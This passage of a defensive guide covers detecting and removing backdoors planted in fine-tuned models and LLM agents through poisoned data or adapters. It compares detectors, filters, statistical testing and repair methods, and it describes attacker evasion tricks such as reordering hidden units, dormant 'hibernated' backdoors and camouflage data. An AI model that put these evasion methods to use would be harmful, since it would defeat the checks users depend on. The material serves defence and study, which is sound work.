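Both cut-offs are uncertain because each is the highest score among only four clean adapters. Another clean adapter drawn from the same population has a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four, so the expected false-alarm rate for each cut-off is about 20%. In the study's experiment with the longer trigger, a clean adapter scored 0.031 on the behavioural test, above the cut-off. Raising the cut-off to 0.10 would have avoided this false alarm but missed about a fifth of the poisoned adapters.

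The bicycle firm can copy the behavioural test by pasting stickers, logos, borders and watermarks on photographs of damaged bicycles and counting how many the sorter then labels "sound". It should compare the counts with the sorter's error rate on the same photographs before they were altered.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar attacks

Weight scanning did much better in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). The detector reduces an adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of four attention matrices in one layer, and a simple classifier uses them to judge whether the adapter is poisoned. In each of three model families, it correctly sorted 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters it hadn't seen before.

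Training the detector takes 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters in every family, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't try to evade it. They found that the best signs of a backdoor were how strongly an update concentrates in a few directions and how unevenly its entries are distributed, while its overall size was among the weakest. The reverse was true in the May study. One possible reason is that the clean and poisoned adapters in the May study all learned the same task, while the clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets.

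A detector's published scores can drop sharply when other researchers test it. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues re-tested BEAT, which adds a harmful question to each input and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse it. BEAT's designers had reported near-perfect detection on aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters. On models with one to four billion parameters, with a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean inputs, BEAT caught between 0% and 2% of inputs with a trigger. Flagging inputs at random at the same rate would have caught 5%. One of the two backdoors tested switched a classifier's labels, which doesn't affect refusals, but the other was the kind BEAT was designed to detect. BEAT has little to measure in small models that don't reliably refuse harmful questions.

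A user who has the weights of both the base and fine-tuned models can compare them. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract one set of weights from the other, find the strongest directions in the difference, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a model has a hidden tendency to steer conversations towards whales, "whale" should appear near the top. The best version of the method ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour among the top ten words in 11 of 12 settings, all based on a single Qwen model with four billion parameters.

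The researchers knew which word to look for, but a real user has to read the lists and notice something odd. An attacker can also hide from each kind of comparison. Training the model not to favour the backdoor's words on ordinary inputs defeated methods that compare outputs or internal activations. Reordering the network's hidden units, or training only the matrices that read from the model's running internal vector, defeated methods that compare weights, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

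Comparing the fine-tuned model's weights with the base model's can miss a backdoor that was already in the base. Both sets of weights contain it, so it largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

### What SCOUT catches

SCOUT, the text filter from Afane and colleagues, examines the training data using a temporary model trained on a balanced subset of it. For each word in a category's examples, SCOUT measures how much deleting the word lowers the model's score for that category, on average. It then discards every example in the category that contains one of the words with the largest average drops, and the final model is trained on the rest. This adds 19% to 32% to the training time.

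Afane and colleagues report how often the attack works after filtering, not the share of poisoned examples SCOUT finds. The table averages their results over six dataset-model combinations for the first four triggers and over three models for the last two.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | With STRIP | With SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 97% | 19% | 12% |
| A fixed sentence | 97% | 24% | 12% |
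| A sentence structure | 77% | 48% | 33% |
| A biblical writing style | 97% | 59% | 49% |
| The name of an invented app, in notes on mental health | 98% | 89% | 33% |
| The word "fever", in descriptions of symptoms | 86% | 58% | 28% |

SCOUT works best when the trigger is a particular word. When the trigger was a writing style, which has no single word to delete, the attack still worked about half the time. The method also assumes that the user knows which category the attacker wants. A user who doesn't would have to run it on every category and lose good examples from each, because SCOUT flags a fixed top percentage of words even when the data are clean.

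### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the firm pastes a yellow sticker on 100 photographs of damaged bicycles and the sorter calls all of them "damaged". If the sticker really worked with probability *p* on each photograph, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)^100. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of this result satisfies

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

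The firm can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the sticker works less than about 3% of the time. For *n* trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3/*n*. With 60 malicious test prompts, the adapter study could only rule out rates above about 5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure.

The trials have to be independent, so a hundred photographs of one bicycle don't count as a hundred trials. Testing more stickers also weakens the claim the firm can make about all of them together. If it tests 20 stickers on 100 photographs each and sees no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate that holds for all 20 at once, with 95% confidence, is about 6%.

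None of this applies to a sticker the firm didn't try. In the May study, the three adapters poisoned with the longer trigger responded to that trigger 67% to 90% of the time, but to the RFC citation only 0% to 2% of the time. A tester who tried only the citation would have cleared all three.

The figures also don't apply to targeted poisoning. A hundred damaged bicycles chosen at random can show how the sorter does on similar bicycles, but the seller trained it to make an exception for a particular cracked frame. The sorter trained only on trusted photographs is useful here too, if a mechanic checks every bicycle on which the two sorters disagree. That sorter will be less accurate, so the mechanic will spend some time on disagreements caused by ordinary errors rather than poisoning.

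### Starting again from something clean

If a test finds a backdoor, the firm needs to know whether it came from the base model or the photographs. The firm can train a new last layer on the same base, using only its own photographs. If the sticker still triggers the backdoor, the base model is the likely source.

If the poison came in with the photographs, the most dependable repair is to go back to a version of the model saved before they arrived, because that version never trained on the poison. To do this, the firm needs dated copies of the model and a record of when each photograph arrived. It also loses whatever the sorter has learned since then. If it can't go back, it can retrain from the clean base without the suspect sellers' photographs, though this fails if enough poisoned ones remain.

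Switching to a different base model removes an inherited backdoor, but fine-tuning the new model on the same poisoned photographs would plant the dealer's trigger again. Starting again with two thousand photographs takes little computation, and most of the work is checking the new base model and the data. A firm that has spent months adapting a large language model has more reason to try a repair.

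### Repairing the model in place

The simplest repair is to train further on trusted data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) tested this on speech models with a backdoor triggered by a particular person's voice. Fine-tuning on clean recordings reduced the backdoor's success rate in Whisper, a speech recogniser, to 2.3% or less, even when the recordings didn't include that person. In a system that combined speech with a language model, the rate fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

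Attackers can also prepare for this repair. One example is the lasting backdoors of Cui and colleagues. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes another, an attack on software-writing agents that strengthens a backdoor to survive later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning language-model agents on a new trigger erased only about half of the backdoors. They added a second step, in which the defender trains the model to behave normally when that new trigger appears. Afterward, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. Training the model to continue with the user's task reached that level in 21 of 22 runs, while training it to announce the trigger and decline did so in 14 of 18. Training it to continue with the task lowered ordinary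 performance by about four percentage points.

When the attacker had planted several backdoors, the repair cleared 19 of 21. Even when the model behaved normally, traces of the old trigger remained in its middle layers. The results are encouraging, but the defender's triggers came from the same short list as the attacker's, which included place names, languages and a formal style. The experiments also didn't test attackers who had prepared for the repair.

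A repair limited to the attention layers could also miss the backdoor. In the May adapter study, replacing the outputs of one kind of feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 with those of a clean adapter cut the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Doing the same to one kind of attention matrix never cut it below 47%. Users need both the trigger and a clean adapter to run this experiment on their own model.

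*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights so that they no longer write along the internal direction the backdoor uses. Editing the middle and late layers removed most of the backdoor and reduced the model's general ability by 0.21%. Also editing the early layers removed it completely but raised that loss to 3.45–4.05%. Since the firm won't know which layers contain its backdoor, it should retrain every layer on trusted photographs and accept some loss of accuracy.

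Pruning is the other classic repair. Fine-pruning, from 2018, is based on the theory that a backdoor uses units that clean inputs don't activate. In *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026), pruning image models this way stopped the backdoor only after removing so many units that accuracy on clean inputs fell substantially.

Li and colleagues tested two newer repairs on language models with a backdoor that makes them answer harmful requests written in a Shakespearean style. Antidote sets to zero the parameters that contribute most to harmful answers. Safe LoRA adjusts the LoRA layers that deviate most from the direction of the base model's safety training. The figures are the percentage of 50 triggered requests that the model answered.

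| Model | Before Antidote | After Antidote | Before Safe LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 94 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 64 | 98 | 74 | 62 |
| Llama, 3 billion, aligned | 84 | 44 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 70 | 70 | 62 | 36 |
| Qwen, 4 billion, aligned | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 |

Antidote clearly helped one model and badly damaged another. The Llama model that went from 64% to 98% also began answering 88% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 4%. Safe LoRA did not cause this damage, but with 50 requests per test, only its 26-point improvement on the Qwen model is clearly larger than chance variation. Neither method reliably removed a second backdoor that was stored in the model's input table of word vectors, because neither changes that table.

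### Why to test again after every change

A repair is itself a round of training, so the firm should test the repaired model as if it were new. One reason is that fine-tuning can activate a dormant backdoor. Jin and colleagues built backdoors that work this way, following several earlier attacks. One of these, Hibernated Backdoor, arranges the weights so that training on clean data pushes them in the same direction as training on the backdoor would, and the user's own training then strengthens the backdoor.

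Deleting data can have the same effect. The attacker in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* plants poisoned images together with camouflage images that keep the backdoor dormant. The backdoor activates when the model's owner later removes the camouflage's influence from the model. A bicycle seller could trigger this by asking the firm to delete some of his photographs and their influence on the sorter. Retraining from scratch without the camouflage would not be safe either if the poisoned images stayed in the data.

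*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* studies backdoors that appear only when someone merges the model with another. Clarke and colleagues found that even a well-meant update can turn weak poison into a working backdoor when it adds clean examples of the same kind.

The firm should rerun its tests after each new batch of photographs, merge, deletion or repair. Reusing the same stickers and photographs makes the results comparable with the last version's, and adding a few new stickers each time covers triggers that earlier rounds missed. The firm should also keep the previous version until the new one passes, in case it needs to go back.
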